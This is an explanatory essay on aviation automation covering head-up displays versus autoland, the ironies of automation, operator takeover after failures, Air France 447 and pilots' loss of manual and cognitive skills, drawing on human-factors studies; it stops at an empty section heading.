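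An airline crew has much more to do. In the flying magazine Air Facts, former 737 captain Mike Early describes landing at Oakland with 700 feet of visibility, the minimum for his approach. He switched off the autopilot and automatic throttles and flew using the HUD, entering the fog at about 175 feet. The first officer never looked outside. He called out heights and watched a separate set of instruments, fed by separate radios, so that a fault on one side would make the two sets disagree. Early had about three seconds to decide whether to land. He calls the procedure "very labor-intensive". Only the captain's seat had a HUD, so the first officer could not have flown the approach.

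### How airlines came to land by hand in fog

HUDs began in the 1950s as gunsights for military aircraft, and designers adapted them for airliners in the 1980s. Kaiser (1994) recounts in *Improved Operational Reliability and Safety with HUD* that Alaska Airlines began installing them on its Boeing 727s in late 1987 and eventually equipped 23 of them. Its pilots flew and landed the aircraft themselves in Category IIIa conditions, whereas most earlier airline users had an autopilot fly the landing and used the HUD to monitor it.

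That difference probably explains a dispute over which airline came first. According to *Alaska Airlines recognized for firsts*, the magazine Air Transport World credited Alaska as the first carrier to take off and land in Category III weather with a HUD, in 1989. Aviation Week's *HUDS GO BACK MORE YEARS* notes that Swissair had already been flying the MD-81 to a 50-foot decision height with a HUD for seven years. Both accounts can be right if Swissair's pilots were monitoring an autopilot and Alaska's were flying by hand.

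Horizon Air, a regional airline in the north-western United States, won approval in June 1995 to land its Dash 8 turboprops by hand in Category III conditions. Flight International reported that the airline was equipping all 23 aircraft to do so for about $12 million, or a little over $500,000 each. On January 11, 1996, thick fog cut visibility in Portland, Oregon, to about 980 feet for much of the day. Many airlines diverted or delayed flights, while Horizon's Dash 8s made 20 landings in Category III conditions. An airline executive said the same weather would have caused major disruption a year earlier.

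Southwest Airlines had more than 70 737s with HUDs in service by then. Early says that one of Southwest's main reasons for buying his employer, Morris Air, was to get a HUD system that the FAA had already approved. UPS chose HUDs for its 59 Boeing 727s, which could land only in Category I conditions and whose flights had been cancelled or delayed in bad winter weather. The airline had considered upgrading the autopilots for Category II, but this was "expensive and difficult", according to Flight Dynamics, quoted by FlightGlobal. Flight Dynamics made the HUDs, so it had an interest in saying this. It could also deliver them within six months, which must have appealed to UPS.

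### Have airlines backed away from autoland?

In a talk at Google about his 2015 book, Mindell said that some airlines and their pilots were "backing away" from autoland in favour of HUDs. He called autoland a brittle, high-stress way to land. With a HUD, he said, the pilot follows the same procedures in any weather, steering by cues displayed over the runway or where it will appear.

Mindell named no airline and gave no numbers, and UPS and Horizon appear to have adopted HUDs for a different reason. Neither airline had been able to land those aircraft in dense fog at all, so they weren't giving up automatic landings, and a HUD was a quick and affordable way to make such landings possible. The FAA's rules don't show a retreat from autoland either, since they allow crews to land in Category III conditions by hand, automatically or with a combination of the two. In practice, automatic systems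 can still land in lower visibility. *Head Up and Eyes Out Enabling Equivalent Visual Operations* (Barber, Schwab and Zimmerman, 2013), which argues for HUDs, gives 600 feet as the lowest visibility for landing by hand, while fail-operational autoland can go down to 300.

Autoland is allowed in lower visibility than the HUD mainly because it has more redundancy, not because any rule reserves thick fog for machines. The FAA classes the usual HUD as fail-passive. It accepts in principle that two independent HUDs, one for each pilot, might make a fail-operational system, but the manufacturer would have to prove this in special tests. Even a perfect landing system would gain little from operating in visibility below 300 feet, because pilots also have to steer off the runway and taxi. A pilot who commented on Early's article recalled an automatic landing at San Francisco in 600 feet of visibility,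 after which the crew took 20 minutes to find the gate.

The consistent procedures Mindell describes are an advantage, because a pilot who uses the HUD on every flight practises most of what a foggy landing requires. But the procedure still varies with the weather. Early had to brief his first officer at length for the Oakland approach, and the Embraer's HUD has a separate mode for Category IIIa. The FAA tells operators to keep procedures as similar as possible across the categories, whichever system they use.

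The claim that autoland is brittle is weaker. A HUD pilot follows cues that a computer calculates from the same radio signals, and Mindell described the HUD as highly automated and very dependent on software. If a passing aircraft distorts the localizer signal, it can mislead the HUD pilot as well as the autopilot. The important difference is that the HUD pilot already has the controls when something fails. As for stress, Early's first officer was so tense that he whooped loudly at touchdown. A retired Boeing 777 pilot, commenting on the same article, wrote that even after many automatic landings he still tensed up when he passed 50 feet with nothing in sight. These anecdotes don't show that either method is less stressful.

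Mindell also pointed to the space shuttle, which had an autoland system that never landed it. Instead, the commander flew by hand, following the system's cues on a HUD. Mindell said that pilots disliked the idea of automatic landing or never had a chance to test it. Those reasons apply much less to airlines, whose crews can practise automatic landings in clear weather on ordinary flights and use their engines to go around. The shuttle landed as a glider and had only one attempt. Its history shows what its pilots preferred, but is weak evidence of which method is safer for an airliner.

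### Accuracy

The FAA sets the same touchdown limits for an autopilot and for a pilot following cues. Each of three outcomes must have a probability of no more than one in a million: touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway, touching down more than 2,700 feet past it, and landing with the outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centreline. On a runway 150 feet wide, that last limit is 5 feet from the edge. If touchdown points followed a bell curve centred midway between 200 and 2,700 feet, their standard deviation could be no more than about 260 feet.

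Such limits are harder to verify for people than for machines. Engineers can simulate millions of autopilot landings, but pilots have to fly each of theirs in real time. For hand-flown systems, the FAA requires manufacturers to include differences between pilots in the assessment. Even so, a manufacturer has to estimate the rate of very rare bad landings from a sample that probably contains none, and people may make rare large errors that a bell curve would not predict.

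The available experiments compare the HUD with ordinary instruments, not with autoland. In *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, Haines and Fischer (1980) had eight airline pilots fly approaches in a NASA 727 simulator, some with a HUD and some with conventional instruments. The pilots followed the approach path more accurately with the HUD, both vertically and from side to side. This is evidence that a HUD makes hand-flown approaches more accurate, but it can't show whether hand-flown landings match an autopilot's.

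A HUD also changes where pilots look. In *Head-up transition behavior of pilots with and without head-up display*, eight Boeing 727 pilots each flew 31 simulated approaches. Without the display, they generally didn't look outside until they were below the cloud. With it, all but one stayed head-up after coming out of the cloud. That should help a pilot who has three seconds to find the runway, as long as the pilot also notices what is on it.

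### Looking without noticing

Haines and Fischer tested this in the same experiment. Each pilot flew 18 approaches with a HUD and 13 with conventional instruments, through low visibility, turbulence and shifting wind. On some approaches, an obstacle unexpectedly appeared on the runway. Pilots took 4.13 seconds on average to respond to it with the HUD and 1.75 seconds without. Two of the eight pilots never saw the obstacle with the HUD, although they were looking straight through the glass towards it.

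At 140 knots, an aircraft covers more than 560 feet in the extra 2.4 seconds. But eight pilots is a very small sample, and researchers can surprise each pilot only once or twice before he or she starts looking for obstacles. The HUD and the instrument panel also differed in more than position. The HUD had modern computer-drawn symbols and was in focus at a distance, while the panel had traditional dials and was about a metre away.

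*Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, Jeffry Long's 1994 University of Illinois thesis, removed most of these differences. In it, 32 pilots flew simulated approaches with the same symbols at the same optical distance, either in the forward view or lower down. Each pilot met one unexpected event in the outside scene. With the symbols in the forward view, pilots switched sooner from instruments to the runway and generally controlled the flight path better, but they responded more slowly to the unexpected event. Putting symbols over the scene therefore seems to cause some of the delay, which doesn't come only from old dials or refocusing.

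Researchers call this cognitive tunnelling. A person concentrates on the symbols and takes in little of the scene behind them, even though both are in plain view. Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001), in *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*, studied it with 32 young men in a simple flight simulation. The participants had to hold a height of 100 feet and follow a winding trail of markers on the ground. A digital height reading sometimes appeared directly over the trail, sometimes elsewhere on the screen, and sometimes not at all.

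When the height reading lay over the trail, people held their height better than with no reading but followed the trail less accurately. When it was about 8 degrees or more away, they still held their height better and followed the trail as accurately as with no reading. Foyle and colleagues suggest that moving the eyes may remind people to attend to something else, while people looking at overlapping symbols may not realise what they are missing. The study did not require subjects to be pilots, and the task was far simpler than landing.

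This suggests that designers should move numbers away from the centre of the HUD, but the guidance cue has to stay over the place where the pilot most needs to see the runway. Zuschlag and Hayashi found some reason to think that symbols aligned with the real scene interfere less than others. They also report that pilots tend to ask for more information on the HUD, although unnecessary items slow their responses to outside events. In general, though, they found that HUD users detect outside events at least as fast as users of panel instruments. Foyle and colleagues cite work by Wickens and Long in which the result depended on whether the event was expected. A HUD can therefore help pilots see the runway sooner but delay their noticing something unexpected, such as a truck.

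Tunnelling probably matters less in dense fog than in clearer weather. With 600 feet of visibility, an aircraft at 140 knots reaches an object about 2.5 seconds after the pilot could first see it. A pilot who takes 4.13 seconds to respond is too late, and even one who takes 1.75 seconds has little chance of avoiding it. Autoland doesn't look for obstacles, so in such fog controllers have to keep the runway clear whichever system the crew uses. When visibility is better, a pilot who notices an obstacle quickly can still go around, so the HUD's delay could cause a collision. Mindell saw an advantage in using the HUD in all weather, but this also exposes pilots to its attention problem in clearer weather.

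A pilot who monitors an autoland could in principle spend more time looking out, since they don't have to make constant corrections to follow a cue. These experiments don't show whether pilots do so.

### A HUD as the autopilot's backup

An airline can combine the two systems. In a hybrid landing system, a fail-passive autopilot flies the aircraft while the pilot watches through a HUD with its own guidance. If the autopilot disconnects near the ground, the pilot takes the controls and follows the HUD to touchdown. Hutchinson (1989), in *The Hybrid Landing System*, argued from an airline pilot's point of view that this could give fail-operational protection for significantly less money than a traditional fail-operational system. Long (1990), in *HUD Potential for Narrow-Bodied Air Carrier Aircraft*, expected such a system to qualify for landings with as little as 300 feet of visibility, at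 a time when 727 crews flying by hand with a HUD were limited to 700 feet.

The HUD helps a monitoring pilot even if nothing fails. Its symbols show where the aircraft is going, so the pilot can check the autopilot against the runway as it appears. Barber, Schwab and Zimmerman describe this as a way to monitor the control loop independently without being in physical control. A backup of a different design is also less likely than a third copy of the autopilot to have the same software fault, although a distorted signal from the ground could still cause errors in both the backup and the autopilot.

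The FAA accepts hybrid systems if each part would be suitable for Category III on its own and the combination is as safe as a conventional system with the same limits. It also requires the automatic system to be the primary one all the way to touchdown, so the pilot steers by hand only when something has gone wrong.

The benefit then depends on how reliably the pilot takes over. In the earlier invented example, a fail-passive autopilot stopped working below 200 feet once in 90,000 landings. If pilots completed the landing safely 99% of the time, there would be one dangerous landing in 9 million. At 90%, there would be one in 900,000. In the simulator study of the eight 727 pilots, those who took control from the autopilot did so quickly and smoothly, with or without the HUD. That is encouraging, but pilots in an experiment expect something to happen, unlike a crew whose last few hundred automatic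 landings went perfectly.

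## What happens when the operator must take over

People who want to keep pilots flying by hand expect takeovers from an autopilot to go badly, while supporters of autoland expect them to be very rare or to go well enough. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the best-known case for expecting takeovers to go badly.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation" in 1983, four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) recounts that investigators found operators' errors had contributed to the accident, and that managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators from such systems. Bainbridge replied that automation seldom removes the operator, since designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person.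 Designers also make mistakes, and the leftover tasks may be an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job.

Much of the operator's remaining work is watching the machine. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch a source of information effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. A common way to keep operators attentive was to make them write down instrument readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

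Operators also struggle to judge a machine that is better than they are at the job. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" if the owners installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, since the operator then has little basis for overruling it.

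When the machine fails, the operator needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process and work out what it would do next and how they would have to respond. An operator who suddenly has to take over starts with little more than the current readings.

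When the operator must take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but is likely to be out of practice. An unpractised operator makes clumsy corrections and can't easily tell whether the plant's odd response comes from the fault or from the last correction. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

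Her argument applies only to systems that rely on a person to step in. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If designers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. Operators can handle a shutdown if the process can safely run on for several minutes while they work out what is happening. When they have less time than that but more than a few seconds, they may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking.

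The argument doesn't clearly favour simplifying the task either. Bainbridge, too, saw little point in an operator who only carries out a computer's instructions. She also wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they never had to think about it. Both points count against having a pilot follow a guidance cue.

She also described evidence that an autopilot can help in an emergency. In one study, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. They planned more deeply when the emergency was in the aircraft itself, perhaps because they didn't have to steer. So the effect of automation in an emergency depends on whether the automation itself has failed.

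### Failing to notice

Wiener and Curry asked in 1980 whether people detect a failure sooner when monitoring or when flying. Early answers conflicted. Strauch describes work by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand. A study that Bainbridge cites found that manual control gave better results with a single control task, but an autopilot gave better results in a cockpit simulator, where pilots had more to do.

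*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments, with 40 people on a desktop flight simulation, on what makes people miss a machine's failures. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults. Participants tracked a moving symbol and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. The system corrected most of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block, and the participant had to catch the rest.

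For some participants, the system caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. People with the alternating system soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, whereas those with the steady system went on missing many more. The difference was significant in every block except the first. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The people who had used the steady system improved but still didn't catch up, even though the experimenters had warned everyone at the start that the system was unreliable.

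The researchers thought that people quickly form a fixed opinion of a consistent machine and stop checking it. Competition for attention must also matter, because when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the machine was consistent. Boredom alone doesn't easily explain this, although the sessions lasted only 30 minutes. A pilot in fog has to do more than watch the autopilot, so the experiments with several tasks are probably closer to a real cockpit.

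Whether the steady system caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference. This doesn't support Wiener and Curry's guess that moderately reliable devices are the most dangerous, but both systems were far less reliable than an airliner's autopilot. In later experiments with more realistic reliability, people had to catch a single failure over three sessions. They monitored poorly, and got worse as they gained experience with the system. Designers can't easily fix this by making a machine less consistent. Bainbridge warned that adding artificial failures would make operators distrust the machine.

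### Recovering after the failure

An operator who notices a failure still has to deal with it. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) gave 30 students a game in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen. The students had to eliminate as many boxes as possible before the boxes reached the centre. They couldn't eliminate all of them, so they needed a strategy.

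The researchers divided the job into monitoring the screen, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out, then tested ten ways of sharing these parts between student and computer. While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out. They did worse when the computer also helped think of options. In half of the trials, the automation stopped three times, for a minute each, and the student had to do everything.

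*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports the recovery results from what appears to be the same experiment. Having the computer carry out the actions helped most in normal running, but it made people worse at recovering when the automation failed.

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and a colleague found a similar problem with automated decisions. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. After the system failed, they took longer to decide, and the delay was associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. The most likely cause was that they had stopped working things out and were passively taking in the program's answers.

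Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Because few of the experiments reported effect sizes, the researchers ranked the designs in each one from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means that a measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

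| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Understanding of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload rating | 12 | −0.24 |

This supports the idea that more automation helps while it works and hurts when it fails. But the correlations show how consistently results moved in one direction, not by how much, so they can't show whether the gains outweigh the losses. The workload result was also borderline, and two experiments found the opposite.

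The trade-off looked much stronger in the six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90 in this group, although only two of the six appear to have measured that performance. Wickens and colleagues suggested that people who choose their own actions understand the situation better and so cope better when the automation fails.

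On this evidence, a pilot following a guidance cue on a head-up display may be nearly as badly prepared to take over as one monitoring autoland, because the cue also chooses the correction. Endsley and Kaber's result, however, favours the head-up display, because the pilot still carries out the corrections. A plainer display without a cue would leave the pilot to choose the corrections as well, but would be harder to fly with. None of these experiments involved landing an aircraft.

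### Professional operators

Most of the participants in these experiments were students with a few hours' practice at most. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone else. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, reported performance after a failure, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts also come from their own work in nuclear plant simulators, which goes back to 1997 according to *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018).

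Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with professional operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. The operators ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with a computer system at one of three degrees of automation. During the tests, a valve failed to close. Operators with more automation handled the failure no worse than the others, and scored higher on the researchers' measure of how well they understood the situation.

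Wickens and colleagues made five objections. The most important is that the valve failed while the computer system kept working. A working assistant might well help people deal with a broken plant, much as an autopilot helps a pilot think about an engine fire. The test of understanding also asked operators which readings mattered, not what the readings were. The study used few crews and did not measure routine performance, and the operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

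Jamieson and Skraaning kept their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), and in 2024 they revisited several airline accidents to show how complicated real automation failures can be. The objection about the valve still limits what their experiment shows. The experiment is good evidence that automation need not leave professionals helpless when the plant breaks, but it can't show how well they would do if the automation itself stopped. With so few crews, finding no significant loss is also weak evidence that there was none.

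### Drivers

A car driver has less training than a plant operator and usually much less time. In one driving simulator study, researchers asked drivers to take over either five or seven seconds before the car reached an obstacle. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 480 feet in five seconds and 670 in seven. Both groups could take control within a couple of seconds. But drivers given five seconds braked more and had less time to check their blind spots, while those given seven used part of the extra time to decide what to do and could avoid braking suddenly. So taking control quickly doesn't show that a driver understands what is happening on the road.

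Merat and Jamson (2009), in *Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?*, had 39 drivers drive a simulated route both manually and with high automation. In a closely related simulator study, drivers responded to critical events much later when the car was driving itself. They may have lost track of the traffic, in which case a better view of it might help. Or they may have been waiting for an alarm that they knew would sound before a collision, in which case the alarm is part of the problem.

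Drivers may not know they are unprepared. Macquarie University's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers "out of the loop" and at risk* reports that people using automated driving systems overestimated their awareness and readiness, and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand. Asking drivers whether they are ready to take over would therefore give unreliable answers.

How much awareness drivers lose depends partly on what they do while the automation drives. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers' awareness deteriorated when they did other tasks, but that automation could improve it if they had a reason to look for things around them. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier research on partial automation as mixed,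 with some studies finding unsuitable levels of workload and others finding about the same workload as in manual driving.

Automation can also reduce awareness when the operator is busy. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023) had people steer a simulated trading ship along the Baltic coast, by hand or with an autopilot, and stopped the simulation to ask them what was happening. High workload and the autopilot each reduced the helmsmen's awareness, and the two losses added up. The largest loss was in predicting what would happen next, which Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to work out.

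### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on May 31, 2009, with 228 people on board. A few hours later, the Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. According to the BEA, the French accident investigator, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected.

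When the autopilot disconnected, the copilots suddenly had to steer and set the power without reliable airspeed readings. At the same moment, the flight control computers switched to a mode that no longer stopped a pilot from raising the nose too far and made the aircraft roll more sharply when the pilot moved the stick. The pilots only had to hold a standard nose angle and power setting until the readings came back, which happened within about a minute.

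Instead, the copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it, and the one flying kept pulling back for most of the descent. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the ocean four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

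The equipment made the stall harder to recognise. The computers rejected extremely low airspeed readings, which silenced the stall warning when the stall was deepest. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to make things worse. The two pilots' control sticks also moved independently, so the other copilot couldn't feel his colleague pulling back.

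The A330's flight director, a pair of bars on the instruments that show where to steer, may also have contributed. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and the BEA thought they might have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. An aid meant to make steering easier can therefore mislead a pilot in the loop.

The copilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable airspeed there, so the BEA recommended that pilots train for both. It also asked regulators to consider a direct display of the angle at which the wings meet the air, and to review when the stall warning and the flight director operate. Mindell's 2015 book treats the crash as a failed handover as well as a failure of the pilots. Keeping the automation running in a reduced form could ease such a handover. The aircraft could still measure its nose angle and engine power, so a computer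 could have held both steady while showing the crew which reading it had lost.

Better information might also have helped. A presentation hosted by NASA advises designers to make an automated system's state visible, to reduce the harm when the system fails. But explanations can burden a busy crew, as they did the Army aviators in Vogl and colleagues' study. The A330's crew already had many messages and alarms to take in, so a clear display of the wings' angle to the oncoming air would probably have helped more than another explanation.

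Flight 447 matches Bainbridge's account closely, except that the automation failed obviously, with an alarm as the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had minutes to think. Crews of other Airbus aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and kept control, so judging whether pilots are a good backup means counting those flights too.

### When keeping the operator helps

An invented example shows why a more reliable machine can lead to more accidents. Suppose a machine fails 100 times in every million runs, and its operators recover from 90% of the failures. The other 10 become accidents. A newer machine fails only 20 times in a million runs, but its operators are out of practice and recover from only 40% of the failures, which leaves 12 accidents. At that recovery rate, the new machine would have to fail fewer than 17 times in a million runs to cause fewer accidents than the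 old one.

This doesn't mean that the operator should go. Without anyone to step in, the better machine would have 20 accidents instead of 12. But operators also cause accidents, for example by interfering with a machine that is working properly. Let f be the number of failures, r the share from which the operator recovers, and e the number of accidents the operator causes. If every failure becomes an accident unless someone recovers from it, the machine alone has f accidents. With an operator, the number is:

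f(1 − r) + e

Keeping the operator reduces accidents only if this is less than f, which simplifies to:

f × r > e

The operator has to prevent more accidents than he or she causes. The table applies this to the two machines, per million runs.

| | Older machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (f) | 100 | 20 |
| Recovery rate (r) | 90% | 40% |
| Accidents the operator prevents (f × r) | 90 | 8 |
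| Accidents with an operator who causes none | 10 | 12 |
| Accidents with an operator who causes 10 | 20 | 22 |
| Accidents without an operator | 100 | 20 |

An operator who causes 10 accidents is well worth having on the older machine but makes the better one slightly more dangerous. As machines improve, f falls, and r may fall with it. An operator can therefore start to cause more accidents than they prevent without making any more mistakes than before.

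In the invented fog landing example, monitoring pilots who recover 90% of the time prevent about 10 accidents in a million landings, so they are worth having if they cause fewer than 10. With three autopilots, pilots have almost no accidents left to prevent. But that calculation covers only the failures that designers anticipated, which did not include the loss of all hydraulic control on the United DC-10 in 1989. Anyone who removes the pilot is assuming that such unforeseen failures are rarer than the accidents pilots cause.

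The same calculation applies to an operator who does a simplified task. Someone who is already steering should recover from failures more often, but could also make a mistake on any run. Suppose the display fails as often as the better machine, 20 times in a million runs, and the operator recovers 95% of the time, so that one failure becomes an accident. Monitoring leads to 12 accidents, so the simplified task is safer only if the operator's own steering errors cause fewer than 11. Keeping someone at the controls is therefore justified only if they fly ordinary landings very well, in addition to taking over quickly and accurately.

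Outside a simulator, r is hard to measure because accident reports cover the recoveries that failed. A crew that holds the nose steady until the airspeed reading comes back may leave little more than a line in a maintenance log.

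## Whether operators lose their skills

In the invented comparison of two machines, the more reliable one led to more accidents because its operators were out of practice and recovered from only 40% of its failures. People who want to keep operators at the controls expect real operators to lose their skills similarly. Supporters of full automation can reply that people forget less than feared, that they can practise in simulators, or that some skills aren't worth keeping. Researchers have tested pilots and, more recently, doctors and programmers, and the results depend heavily on the skill tested.

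### Losing a skill, never gaining it and learning it wrongly

Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, use three terms from the debate about AI in medical training. De-skilling is losing a skill through disuse. Never-skilling is failing to learn a skill that one should have learned. Mis-skilling is learning a flawed version of a skill and believing it is correct.

One trainee doctor had an AI write a patient note that was "flawless" in structure and detail, but the trainee struggled to explain the reasoning behind it, which looks like never-skilling. In a study of mis-skilling, medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right.

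The remedy depends on whether an operator has lost a skill or never learned it. An older captain and a new copilot may both fly badly by hand, but the captain has probably forgotten what the copilot never learned. A few practice flights might restore the captain's skill, while the copilot would need proper training.

De-skilling and never-skilling also require different evidence. To show de-skilling, researchers need to know how well people did before automation, whereas they can show never-skilling by comparing learners who had the machine with learners who didn't. The main studies of airline pilots tested each pilot only once, so they are better at showing which skills are weak than how the weakness arose.

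### Hand skills and thinking skills

A pilot who flies without automation has to scan the instruments and move the controls, and also keep track of the aircraft's position, remember the next step, do mental arithmetic and notice when an instrument is wrong. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and tested them after four months without flying. Their hand skills had held up well, but their thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

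Airline pilots fly regularly, but they do little of it by hand. Aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett put hand flying at two to seven minutes of an average flight, according to the Volpe Center's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017). In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how this affects the two kinds of skill. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator for about five hours.

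The pilots first followed a programmed route with the autopilot, by hand following the flight director's commands, and by hand with the flight director off. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with everything off. On the way into the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 8% of cases with the autopilot, 23% when following the flight director by hand and 15% with neither. These differences could be due to chance. They had more trouble when they had to abandon the landing and climb away, a busy manoeuvre in which they missed the assigned speed in 14 of 64 hand-flown cases. Overall, Casner and colleagues judged the pilots' hand-flying skills mostly intact.

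Next, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer or its map. All of them had trained thoroughly in this, but none had practised it recently.

| Task | Pilots who got it wrong, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Find the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 |
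| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot finished without making any of the errors the researchers scored. Nearly all the pilots still knew how to work the equipment. They made the serious errors when they lost track of where they were or failed to look up what came next.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, then made some instruments give false readings. When one altimeter began to lag, every pilot said something was wrong, but the five who didn't compare it with the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned altitude. In another test, all the airspeed readings became wrong, as they did on Air France 447. All but one pilot trusted the false speed until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust, and half of them set off the warning between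 four and 13 times.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when they followed the flight director by hand and 7% when they flew with neither. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots lose their thinking skills unless they follow along while the automation works. This is plausible but uncertain, because the study had only 16 pilots and weaker pilots may also be the ones whose minds wander.

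Some of these pilots apparently used the time freed by automation to think about something other than the wider progress of the flight. This counts against a common defence of automation, which is that it frees pilots to do that thinking.

### Recent practice and fine control

Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, and more sensitive measures show that hand skills fade too. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) had 66 Boeing 737 pilots fly a simulator approach by hand with unequal engine thrust, then abandon it. Examiners rated the handling skills of 78% of the pilots as desirable and those of the other 22% as tolerable but clearly weaker.

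The number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the past month predicted performance, but total flying hours did not. The strongest link was with how steadily the pilot held the speed (a correlation of −0.44 between hand-flown approaches and speed variation). Pilots with more recent practice also made smaller, calmer control movements. On average, the pilots in the study had made 25 flights in the past month but had flown only three approaches by hand.

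Ebbatson compared practice with about 74 measures of performance, so about four would look significant by chance. Recent practice was significantly linked to 12 measures. A career spent on less automated aircraft was linked to only six, and not to how closely pilots held their path or speed. So recent practice probably matters, and the evidence that earlier experience protects a pilot's skills is weak. The study can't show that practice causes better flying, because pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often.

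How much practice airline pilots get depends largely on the type of aircraft they fly. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared long-haul with short-haul crews, and captains with copilots, by having 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately, and whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted accuracy better than any other factor tested. However, long-haul pilots lack practice partly because their flights are long, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference comes from automation.

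The studies suggest that hand skills become rough without practice but remain usable, while thinking skills can fail outright. This weakens one argument for simplifying the task, that it keeps operators in practice. A pilot who lands with a head-up display every day practices steering, but steering is the skill that lasts better without practice. Casner and colleagues thought that following the flight director by hand probably doesn't keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp, and the HUD's guidance cue works much like a flight director. A design that leaves the pilot to decide what comes next, as SAFEdeck does at each turn, would exercise more of the skills that the pilots in Casner's study lacked, but nobody has tested whether it preserves those skills over years.

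### Whether lost skill causes accidents

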